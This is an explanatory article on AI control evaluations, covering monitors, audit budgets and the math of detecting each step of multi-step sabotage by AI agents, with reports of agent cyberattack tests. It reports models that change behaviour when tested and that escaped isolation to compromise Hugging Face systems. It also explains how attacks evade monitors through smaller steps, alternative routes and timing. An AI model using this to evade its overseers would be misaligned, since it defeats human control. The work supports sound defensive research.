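# Multi-step attacks and the chance of detecting each step in AI control evaluations

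## What does a control evaluation estimate when sabotage takes several steps?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm even if the system were trying to cause it. Developers run these tests mainly on agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent could do some kinds of damage with a single action, but other kinds would take several actions in sequence, each giving the safeguards another chance to catch the attempt. When sabotage takes several steps, the evaluation should estimate the probability that the agent would complete all of them before anyone noticed.

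### Agents, and why testers assume the worst

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment. Interacting can mean creating files, taking actions on the web or handing work to other agents. Agents act directly on the systems they connect to, whereas earlier generative models mostly produced text or images for a person to use. A coding agent may read hundreds of files, change some of them, run the tests and submit the result before a person checks any of its work.

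OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that on long tasks, the persistence that lets a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Developers try to prevent such actions through alignment, which means training a model to have the behaviour and goals they intend. But they cannot yet guarantee the result, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

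A control evaluation assumes that a model has bad intentions and tests how the safeguards would respond, so developers don't need to determine the model's actual intentions. Testing for good intentions is difficult partly because some recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. Bengio and colleagues count this among the reasons that existing evaluations have lost validity.

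Companies already take precautions against misconduct by their staff without accusing anyone, for example by requiring two signatures on large payments. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind treats untrusted agents as possible "insider threats", like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. But in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Shah notes that AI is "systematically different from humans". The article gives speed and scale as examples, since an agent might act much faster than one employee and in many more places.

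A control evaluation assumes that the agent is hostile and doesn't test whether it is. When Google DeepMind's team analysed a million coding-agent tasks, most of the events that its monitoring flagged involved no adversarial intent. Shah and Flynn report that they often came from agents that misread an instruction or were overeager to reach the user's goal. A control evaluation therefore supports only a conditional claim. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) gives the example that if an agent inside a developer's systems were to go rogue, the monitors would detect it. Similarly, an estimate of 5% for unnoticed sabotage means that about 5 in 100 attempts would succeed, but the evaluation doesn't measure how often an agent would make an attempt.

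### Red team, blue team, monitor and audit budget

A control evaluation is a game between a blue team, the people or models that run the safeguards, and a red team, the people or models that play the attacker. According to an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, evaluations are set up this way because nobody can directly answer whether an AI would be safe if it were scheming, but a red team can find out whether it can build a model that gets past a particular set of safeguards.

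In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk on how to argue that control safeguards suffice, the speaker has the blue team choose its safeguards and write them down before the red team makes the AI play an adversary. This order matters because the result then applies to a definite set of safeguards, not to whatever the blue team might have improvised after seeing the attack. The speaker compares the red team's role with cybersecurity, where companies hire people to act as human attackers. In AI control, the possible attacker is the model itself, so the red team has to supply a hostile version of it.

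The safeguard that matters most for the calculation is the monitor, a program, often another AI model, that examines an agent's actions and raises alarms. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. According to Taylor and colleagues, such a monitor may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), or both. Monitors miss some harmful actions and raise alarms about some harmless ones.

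Reviewers have to investigate the alarms, but they can examine only a limited number of actions closely. That number is the audit budget. In the simplest arrangement, outlined in the talk *AI Control Needs Redteaming*, a trusted model selects the most suspicious few percent of an agent's actions, and humans review only those. This catches a harmful action only if it ranks high enough to reach a reviewer and the reviewer recognises it as harmful.

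OpenAI rations review in a similar way, using a system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers that need little compute screen activity first. An AI reviewer reads what they flag, an agent investigates whatever the reviewer finds suspicious, and human responders come in last. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the classifiers don't flag for further review, in case the screen missed something. Some sensitive workloads skip the screen and go straight to the AI reviewer.

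Redwood Research's *Ctrl-Z*, with its set of tasks called BashBench, brought control evaluations to agents that act over many steps. The sections below explain how the probability is calculated, what the calculation assumes and how well its inputs can be measured. They don't cover the design of safeguards or of the attacks that red teams try against them.

### What counts as a step

A step is an action that an attack needs and that a safeguard has a chance to notice. Actions that the attacker could leave out do not count as steps, and neither do actions that no safeguard examines. An unexamined action may still fail and ruin the attack, but no safeguard can catch it. Shah and Flynn say that Google DeepMind tracks coverage, the fraction of agent traffic that its monitoring reaches. If an attack needs six actions and monitoring does not reach two of them, the safeguards have four chances to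 catch the attack.

Suppose an employee wants to steal from a firm by paying a supplier that does not exist. The theft needs four false entries in the books: one to register the supplier, one to record its invoice, one to confirm that the goods arrived and one to record the payment. A colleague checks new entries as they come in and has a one-in-five chance of spotting each false one.

If the theft needed only one false entry, it would get past the colleague 80 times in 100. With four entries, it gets past about 41 times in 100. This figure comes from multiplying the four chances of a miss, and it holds only if the colleague's chance of spotting each entry stays at one in five throughout. The theft succeeds less often because catching any one of the four entries ends it.

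Real frauds often last long enough to need many entries. The median scheme in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, ran for 12 months, according to a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. A third of schemes lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran beyond five years.

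We cannot calculate the chance of detection from records like these, because the examiners can count only the frauds that somebody found, and nobody knows how many others there were. In a control evaluation, the red team makes every attack, so it knows the total.

The red team's attacks in a control evaluation may not resemble those of a real hostile agent. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method testers used to generate them. A detection chance therefore means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it.

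### Three ways an attempt can end

The safeguards exist to prevent unnoticed completion, in which every step of the attack works and nobody notices any of them before the harm is done. An attempt still belongs in this group if an alarm sounds only after the harm. In other attempts, a safeguard detects a step in time. The remaining attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and nobody notices them. For example, the embezzler mistypes an account number, the bank returns the payment, and the colleague never learns of the attempted theft.

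Testers can easily credit the safeguards with attacks that failed because of the attacker's own mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts in a test, the safeguards detect 500, another 300 fail undetected, and the remaining 200 succeed. A tester could truthfully report that 80% of attempts caused no harm, but the safeguards stopped only 50%, and the other 30% failed because of the attacker's mistakes.

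A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes. If it made none, a later check would catch some of the 300 failed attempts and the rest would get through, so the rate of unnoticed completion would be between 20% and 50%. This is a good reason to report all three outcomes separately, particularly when the next model may be much better at the task than the one tested. AISI avoided the problem in its own comparison by counting misses only among successful attacks. That figure leaves out attempts that failed through the attacker's own mistakes, so whenever there are such failures, it will be higher than the share of all attempts that end in unnoticed completion.

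### Why each chance depends on the earlier misses

The figure of 41 in 100 for the embezzler depends on the assumption that the colleague has the same chance of spotting an entry each time. Dropping that assumption requires conditional probability, which is the probability of one event, A, given that another event, B, has happened. It is the share of the cases where B happened in which A happened too, so P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where the bar means "given".

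Suppose the same theft happens in 1,000 firms. In half of them the colleague reads the entries properly and spots 40% of the false ones, while in the other half the colleague signs without reading and spots none. At the first entry, the 500 careful colleagues catch 200 thefts, which is one in five, as before. The remaining 800 thefts go on to the second entry. Only 300 of these are in firms with a careful colleague, and those colleagues catch 40% of the 300, or 120.

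There are now three different percentages for the second entry, all of them correct:

| What the percentage measures | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts caught at the second entry, out of all that began | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Thefts caught at the second entry, out of those that got past the first | 120 of 800 | 15% |
| Second entries caught if all 1,000 colleagues saw that entry alone | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

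The calculation needs the 15% because that is the detection rate at the second entry among thefts that got past the first. These thefts aren't a fair sample of all the thefts that began, since a larger share of them are in firms where nobody reads the books. In a direct count, 680 of the 1,000 thefts get past both entries. Multiplying 1,000 by the 80% chance of a miss at the first entry and the 85% chance at the second gives the same number. Using the 20% detection rate for both entries gives 640, which makes the checks look better than they are.

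Earlier misses can also raise the chance of detecting a later step. A first false entry might leave something in the books that makes the second look odd, so the colleague would be more likely to spot it. Nobody can know whether earlier misses raise or lower the chance without looking at the particular case.

The detection chance of a step in an AI agent's attack is the probability that a safeguard detects it, given that no safeguard detected an earlier step. The miss chance is one minus that probability. Because the detection chance depends on what happened earlier, a red team cannot reliably measure it for later steps by showing each one to the monitor in isolation. The team has to run attempts from the beginning or reconstruct the situation that the missed steps would have left, including everything the monitor had already processed without flagging.

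## How is the probability of an unnoticed, completed attack computed?

The probability that nobody notices any step of an attack is the product of the miss chances. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, which rearranges to P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Let B be a miss at the first step and A a miss at the second. If d₁ and d₂ are the two detection chances, the probability of missing both steps is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). A third step adds a third factor in the same way, with B now standing for a miss at both earlier steps. For an attack with k steps:

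P(no step noticed) = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ)

The formula is exact even when the steps aren't independent, because each step's detection chance is defined given that the earlier steps were missed. A later section covers cases where one miss makes the next more likely.

### Unequal steps and equal steps

Suppose the embezzler's firm checks payments closely and delivery records hardly at all. The colleague has a 10% chance of spotting the false supplier, 30% for the false invoice, 5% for the false delivery record and 40% for the false payment. Out of 1,000 thefts, 900 get past the first entry, 630 past the second, about 599 past the third and about 359 past the fourth. The probability of completing the theft unnoticed is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 36%.

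If each of the k steps has the same detection chance d, the product becomes (1 − d)^k. With d = 0.2, five steps leave 0.8^5, or 33%, of attacks unnoticed, and ten steps leave 0.8^10, or 11%.

This version needs only two numbers, but using it with an average detection chance when the steps differ always overestimates the chance that an attack goes unnoticed. The reason is that, for a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. The embezzler's four entries have an average detection chance of about 21%, which would put unnoticed thefts at 38% instead of 36%. The error can be much larger. If one of five steps is certain to raise an alarm and the other four never do, the average is 20% and the formula gives 33% when the true chance is zero.

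Averaging over different attacks or workplaces can cause the opposite error, as it did in the earlier example of 1,000 firms.

### How the result responds to the number of steps and the detection chance

The table gives the probability that nobody notices an attack, for equal steps.

| Detection chance per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
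| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

Doubling the number of steps squares the probability, so an attack with a 33% chance of going unnoticed over five steps has an 11% chance over ten. When the chance of detection at each step is small, this probability depends almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by that chance. For example, the product is 1 for twenty steps at 5%, ten at 10% and five at 20%, and the attacks go unnoticed 36%, 35% and 33% of the time.

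Weak monitoring can therefore protect well, but only against attacks with many steps. The chance that an attack is completed unnoticed falls below 1% at 21 steps if each step has a 20% chance of being detected, and at 90 steps if each has a 5% chance.

A mistake in the chance of detecting each step also causes a larger relative error when the attack is longer. If the true chance is 15% and a tester believes it is 20%, the real probability of completing five steps unnoticed is 44% instead of 33%. For ten steps it is 20% instead of 11%, nearly double. A later section covers how precisely testers can measure these chances.

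### What one weak step does to the total

The attacker has to get past every check, so a weak check does not make the others less effective. Suppose that four of five steps each have a 20% chance of detection and no safeguard ever notices the fifth. The fifth step contributes a factor of 1, so the probability that the whole attack goes unnoticed is 0.8^4, or 41%, compared with 33% if the fifth step also had a 20% chance of detection.

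One strong check keeps the probability of an unnoticed attack low, however weak the other checks are, because the product of the chances of evading each check cannot exceed the smallest of them. If four steps each have a 5% chance of detection and a fifth has a 90% chance, the probability of no detection is 0.95^4 × 0.1, or about 8%.

This holds only if the attack needs every step. Suppose a second route to the same harm takes a single step with a 5% chance of detection. An attacker who knows about it would take that route and escape notice 95% of the time, regardless of the five checks on the longer route. Because the attacker needs only one route, a tester has to calculate the product separately for each known route, and an estimate for a well-informed attacker should use the highest result.

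### Adding the chance that a step works

So far the attacker has made no mistakes. Suppose now that the safeguards notice each step with probability 0.2, and that a step they miss works with probability 0.9. Suppose also that a failed step ends the attempt and nobody finds out about it. Each step then has three possible results:

- The safeguards notice it, with probability 0.2.
- They miss it and it works, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
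- They miss it and it fails, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Only attempts with the middle result go on to the next step. Here is what happens to 1,000 attempts at a five-step attack. Some of the sums are off by one because of rounding.

| Step | Attempts that reach it | Noticed | Failed unnoticed | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 720 |
| 2 | 720 | 144 | 58 | 518 |
| 3 | 518 | 104 | 41 | 373 |
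| 4 | 373 | 75 | 30 | 269 |
| 5 | 269 | 54 | 21 | 193 |
| Total | | 576 | 230 | 193 |

The probability that an attack is completed unnoticed is 0.72^5, or 19%. The probability of detection is 0.2 times the share of attempts that reach each step, summed over the steps: 0.2 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + 0.72³ + 0.72⁴) = 0.2 × 2.88 = 58%. Replacing 0.2 with 0.08 gives the probability that an attempt fails unnoticed, which is 23%.

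About 81% of attempts end in detection or failure. At every step, the chances of these two outcomes are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.08, or five to two, so five sevenths of the 81% (58% of all attempts) are detected and two sevenths (23%) fail. In general, if each of k steps is detected with probability d, and an unnoticed step works with probability w, the probability of unnoticed completion is [(1 − d)w]^k. The remaining probability divides between detection and failure in the ratio d to (1 − d)(1 − w).

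An agent that fails more often at its steps is also caught less often. If unnoticed steps succeeded only half the time, the safeguards would detect 33% of attempts instead of 58%, because most attempts would fail before reaching the later checks. Only 1% of attempts would be completed unnoticed. A low detection rate in a test may therefore be due to either an incompetent attacker or a poor monitor.

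These results also depend on the assumption that a failed step ends the attempt. If the agent can instead retry a failed step until it succeeds or is detected, with the same chance of detection on each try, the chance of getting past a step unnoticed rises from 0.72 to 0.72 / 0.92, or 0.78, because the 8% of tries that fail unnoticed now lead to another try. Over five steps, unnoticed completion rises from 19% to 29% and detection from 58% to 71%, since no attempt can now end in unnoticed failure.

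### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Evaluators have collected plenty of data on whether agents can complete long tasks. These data are evidence about w, the chance that a step works, but not about whether a monitor would notice it. They are still a good test of the equal-step formula, because the same mathematics applies to an agent that must succeed at every part of a task and an attacker that must get past every check.

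The best-known data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR. They tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people needed for each. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

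Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain these results. This means that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the task length squares the chance of success, just as doubling k squares (1 − d)^k. The chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one step or as six steps of ten minutes.

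If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, not about three times shorter as predicted, so agents failed short tasks more often than they would at a constant rate.

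Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant if the curve's shape parameter is 1, falls if it is lower and rises if it is higher. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These values fit METR's horizons well, since a four- to sixfold gap between the horizons corresponds to a shape parameter between about 0.63 and 0.82.

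The analysis led Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he estimated that the typical shape parameter for AI agents is about 0.6. At that value, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant rate.

A falling failure rate would be plausible if agents that get through the early part of a task tend to understand it, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance for a hard one. On average, it gets through the first hour 65% of the time and through two hours 48.5% of the time. Its failure rate never changes within any task, but it seems to fall from 35% in the first hour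 to 25% in the second because the tasks that last into the second hour are mostly easy. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success rate against task length can't show that failure rates fall within a task, however much data goes into them. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the two-hour run is more likely to succeed, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in the first hour of a new run. If the rate rises, the two-hour run is less likely to succeed.

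Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, and none of the main analyses showed a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising rate. The newer release gave weaker evidence of a rise, which disappeared when the analysis kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short task that continues for longer. If long tasks are instead harder for agents than their human times suggest, the results would look the same.

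Testing the same kind of task at several lengths avoids part of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 agent runs. For each pairing of a model with a type of task, it compared how well a constant failure rate, a threshold and a straight line fitted the results. The constant rate fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings. In the others, performance followed a threshold, with strong models staying near perfect up to some length and then dropping sharply. With only these three curves, the comparison doesn't rule out a failure rate that changes gradually. The speed of decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model, so a rate measured on one type of task is a poor guide to another.

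Assuming that an agent has the same chance of success at each step is a reasonable first approximation of its ability, but it is risky for predictions far outside the measured range. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but they differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on one curve than on the other. Extending a detection estimate from five steps to fifty by raising it to a power carries a similar risk.

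### The 32-step network attack

AISI's test The Last Ones has numbered steps, unlike METR's tasks, which only have lengths. It simulates an attack on a company network, in which the agent has to steal data from a protected database by finding weaknesses, taking passwords and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

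AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of completing each one would be the 32nd root of 0.6, or about 98.4%. Counting the nine milestones instead gives about 94.5% for each. Because both figures come from the same 6-in-10 result, a per-step probability means little without a definition of a step.

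The average number of steps completed provides a check on whether every step is equally likely to succeed. If each step has the same chance s of success, the expected number completed is s + s² + … + s³². For a model that finishes 3 times in 10, s is about 96.3% and the sum is about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. The same comparison is possible with results from July, when CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of AISI, published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and included figures for the leading American models.

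| Model | Attempts completed | Average step reached | Average if steps were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Leading US models, July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 25 and 27 |

With ten attempts per model, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but they all go in the same direction. If every step were equally hard, many attempts would fail early, since every attempt has to face the early steps. The models got further than that before they stopped, which suggests that the harder steps come later.

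Some attempts may also have stopped because each was limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. Another model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with a stronger one up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a stall could come from one step that is too difficult or from a weak ability to plan over a long task, neither of which the equal-step formula accounts for.

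A shorter attack can be harder to complete than a longer one. AISI's second test, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The version of Mythos Preview that completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts completed this one in only 3 of 10, or about 84% per step. At the 98.4% per step implied by its result on the longer attack, it would have completed Cooling Tower about nine times in ten. Predicting success requires some measure of how hard each step is, as well as the number of steps. Similarly, the steps of one attack may be much easier for a monitor to notice than those of another.

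The newest result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, which describes a harder simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Because the agents had to find their own way in, there is no fixed list of steps from which to calculate a probability per step. An error in the network's set-up gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

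None of these tests measured whether an agent could complete an attack unnoticed. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and CAISI notes that agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

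The results show how quickly w can change from one model to the next. If w rose from 0.9 to 1 in the five-step example, the probability of unnoticed completion would increase from 19% to 33% and the probability of detection from 58% to 67%, with no change in the monitor.

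## How does a limited audit budget set the chance of catching a step?

Because reviewers catch a step only if they read it and recognise it as harmful, its detection chance is the product of two probabilities:

d = P(reviewers read the step) × P(they recognise it, given that they read it)

The audit budget limits the chance that reviewers check a given attack step, and their skill determines the chance that they recognize it when they do. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for checking shipments for pests, makes the same distinction and calls the second probability "efficacy of detection". It advises inspectors not to assume 100%, because an infected plant may show no symptoms and people make mistakes, and gives 80% as an example.

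### Reading actions at random

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of which are steps in an attack, and reviewers read five actions that they pick at random. The first step is among the 95 unread actions with probability 95/100. If it is, 94 of the other 99 actions are unread, so the second step also escapes with probability 94/99, and so on:

P(reviewers read none of the four) = 95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 = 81.2%

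The chance that they read at least one is therefore 18.8%. In general, if an attack has k steps among n actions and reviewers read m of those actions, they read none of the steps with probability C(n − k, m) / C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Now suppose that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they read. They may still miss an attack after reading one or more of its steps:

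| Steps that reviewers read | Probability | Chance that they recognise none of them | Contribution to the miss chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.19% | 100% | 81.19% |
| 1 | 17.65% | 20% | 3.53% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.02% | under 1% | under 0.001% |

The last column adds up to 84.8%, so reviewers catch the attack 15.2% of the time.

The equal-step formula from the previous section comes close to the exact chance of catching the attack. Reviewers read 5% of the actions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read, so d = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.04)^4, or 15.1%. The exact figure is slightly higher because when one step goes unreviewed, the others are more likely to be reviewed. The gap grows when reviewers read a large share of the actions. If they read five actions out of ten and four belong to an attack, they read at least one of the four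 97.6% of the time, while the approximation gives 93.8%.

The International Plant Protection Convention recommends a similar shortcut when inspectors examine less than 5% of a shipment. Its formula uses the share of bad items, with the number of items examined as the exponent. For the agent's 100 actions, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.8)^5, or 15.0%. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, also plans its sample sizes with an approximation.

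Random review needs a large budget to be effective against a short attack. Reviewers would have to read about 20 of the 100 actions to catch the four-step attack half the time, and 66 to catch it 95% of the time. If the agent took 1,000 actions and reviewers still read only five, their chance of catching the attack would fall from 15% to 1.6%.

The chance of catching an attack also depends on whether reviewers pick single actions or whole tasks. Suppose the 100 actions make up 20 tasks of five actions each, and reviewers spend their budget on reading one task in full. If all four steps are in the same task, reviewers have a 5% chance of picking that task, and they would then almost certainly recognise at least one step. Their chance of catching the attack is therefore about 5%, compared with 15% when they read five scattered actions. Pests that cluster in part of a shipment are harder to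 find for the same reason. However, reading a whole task may help reviewers recognise a step that looks harmless by itself (covered in a later section).

### Many small steps or a few large ones

An attacker may be able to do the same harm in many small steps or a few large ones. More steps give reviewers more chances to read one, but each may be harder to recognise as harmful. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when someone could take a little fuel from many places or a lot from a few.

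*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) examined a hypothetical storage pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies of 96 pins each. The thief needs 384 pins, the equivalent of four assemblies. Inspectors check 100 assemblies at random, using three types of instrument. They check 25 with an instrument that can detect one missing pin, 65 with one that detects a loss only if about 30% of the pins are missing, and 10 with one that detects only an empty assembly.

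A thief who took one pin from each of 384 assemblies would almost certainly be detected, because the sensitive instrument would very probably be used on at least one of them. A thief who emptied four assemblies would have about a 15% chance of being detected. The lowest chance, 13%, comes from an intermediate strategy of taking just under 30% of the pins from each of 14 assemblies.

A per-step detection chance measured on an attack with five large steps does not apply to an attack that does the same harm in twenty small ones. If smaller steps are harder to recognise, raising the per-step miss chance from the five-step attack to the power of 20 would overestimate the safeguards' chance of catching the longer attack.

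### Ranking actions by suspicion

A monitor that selects the most suspicious actions for review can improve on random review. Reviewers then read a step only if its suspicion score is high enough. Suppose they can read 5% of actions, 60% of attack steps score in that top 5%, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attack steps they read. The chance of detecting a step is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, compared with 4% under random review. If that chance stays at 48% after each miss, reviewers would catch 93% of four-step attacks instead of 15%. Even a perfect ranking could not raise the chance of detecting a step above 80%, because reviewers would still recognise only 80% of the attack steps they read.

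The audit budget limits how many false alarms the monitor can raise. Suppose a fraction *a* of all actions belongs to attacks, and the monitor flags a fraction *t* of these and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). Reviewers must then read a fraction *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f* of all actions. When attacks are rare, this is close to *f*, so a team that can read 1% of actions can handle a false alarm rate of about 1%.

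To reduce false alarms, the team has to raise the score at which the monitor flags an action, and some attack steps will then score too low to be flagged. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical monitor, again assuming that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they read.

| Share of actions that reviewers can read | Attack steps above the threshold | Detection chance per step | Four-step attacks caught | Caught by random review |
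|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 48% | 93% | 15% |
| 1% | 35% | 28% | 73% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 12% | 40% | 0.3% |

If agents become ten times as active and the number of reviewers stays the same, the team moves from the second row to the third. It catches fewer attacks even though the monitor and the reviewers are as good as before. A detection chance measured in a control evaluation therefore holds only for the test's ratio of reviews to actions.

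Auditing only the actions that a monitor ranks highest also cannot show how common harmful actions are, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative. The International Plant Protection Convention notes the same limit for targeted sampling, which it accepts when the only aim is to find pests. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity, as OpenAI does with 5%, can help to estimate how common harmful actions are.

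### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects ten records, so 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion. The table assumes that the detector flags all 20.

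| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which in the notation used above gives:

P(attack | alarm) = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the share of attacks the detector flags. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are true even if the detector flags only 70% of intrusive records.

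The detector in the table misses no attacks, but somebody has to read its alarms, and a high share of them are false. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, and that automatic rules raise more than 30,000 alerts. If privacy officers had time for 300 of these alerts and picked them at random, an employee whose snooping raised one alert would have about a 1% chance of being investigated.

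False alarms may also make reviewers less careful. Axelsson argued that security staff would soon ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, even if they had time to check each one. He found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, factories and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

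Results from control evaluations call for caution because attacks are much more common in them than in ordinary use. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of attack actions and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the actions in a test belong to attacks, 98% of the alarms are true. If one action in 10,000 belongs to an attack, only 0.6% of the alarms are true. Reviewers who recognised 80% of harmful actions in the test might recognise fewer after reading hundreds of false alarms in a row. False alarms also build up the longer an agent runs.

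### When the attacker chooses the moment

The calculations so far treat the timing of an attack as fixed. An attacker who can see when inspections happen may prefer to wait until the inspector has used them up. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed this problem for treaties that allow an inspector to examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

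In the simplest version of the game, an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the inspected party may violate the treaty once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it. If the violation succeeds, the inspected party gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector detects it, the inspected party receives a penalty of b and the game ends. The inspected party sees each inspection, so it knows how many are left.

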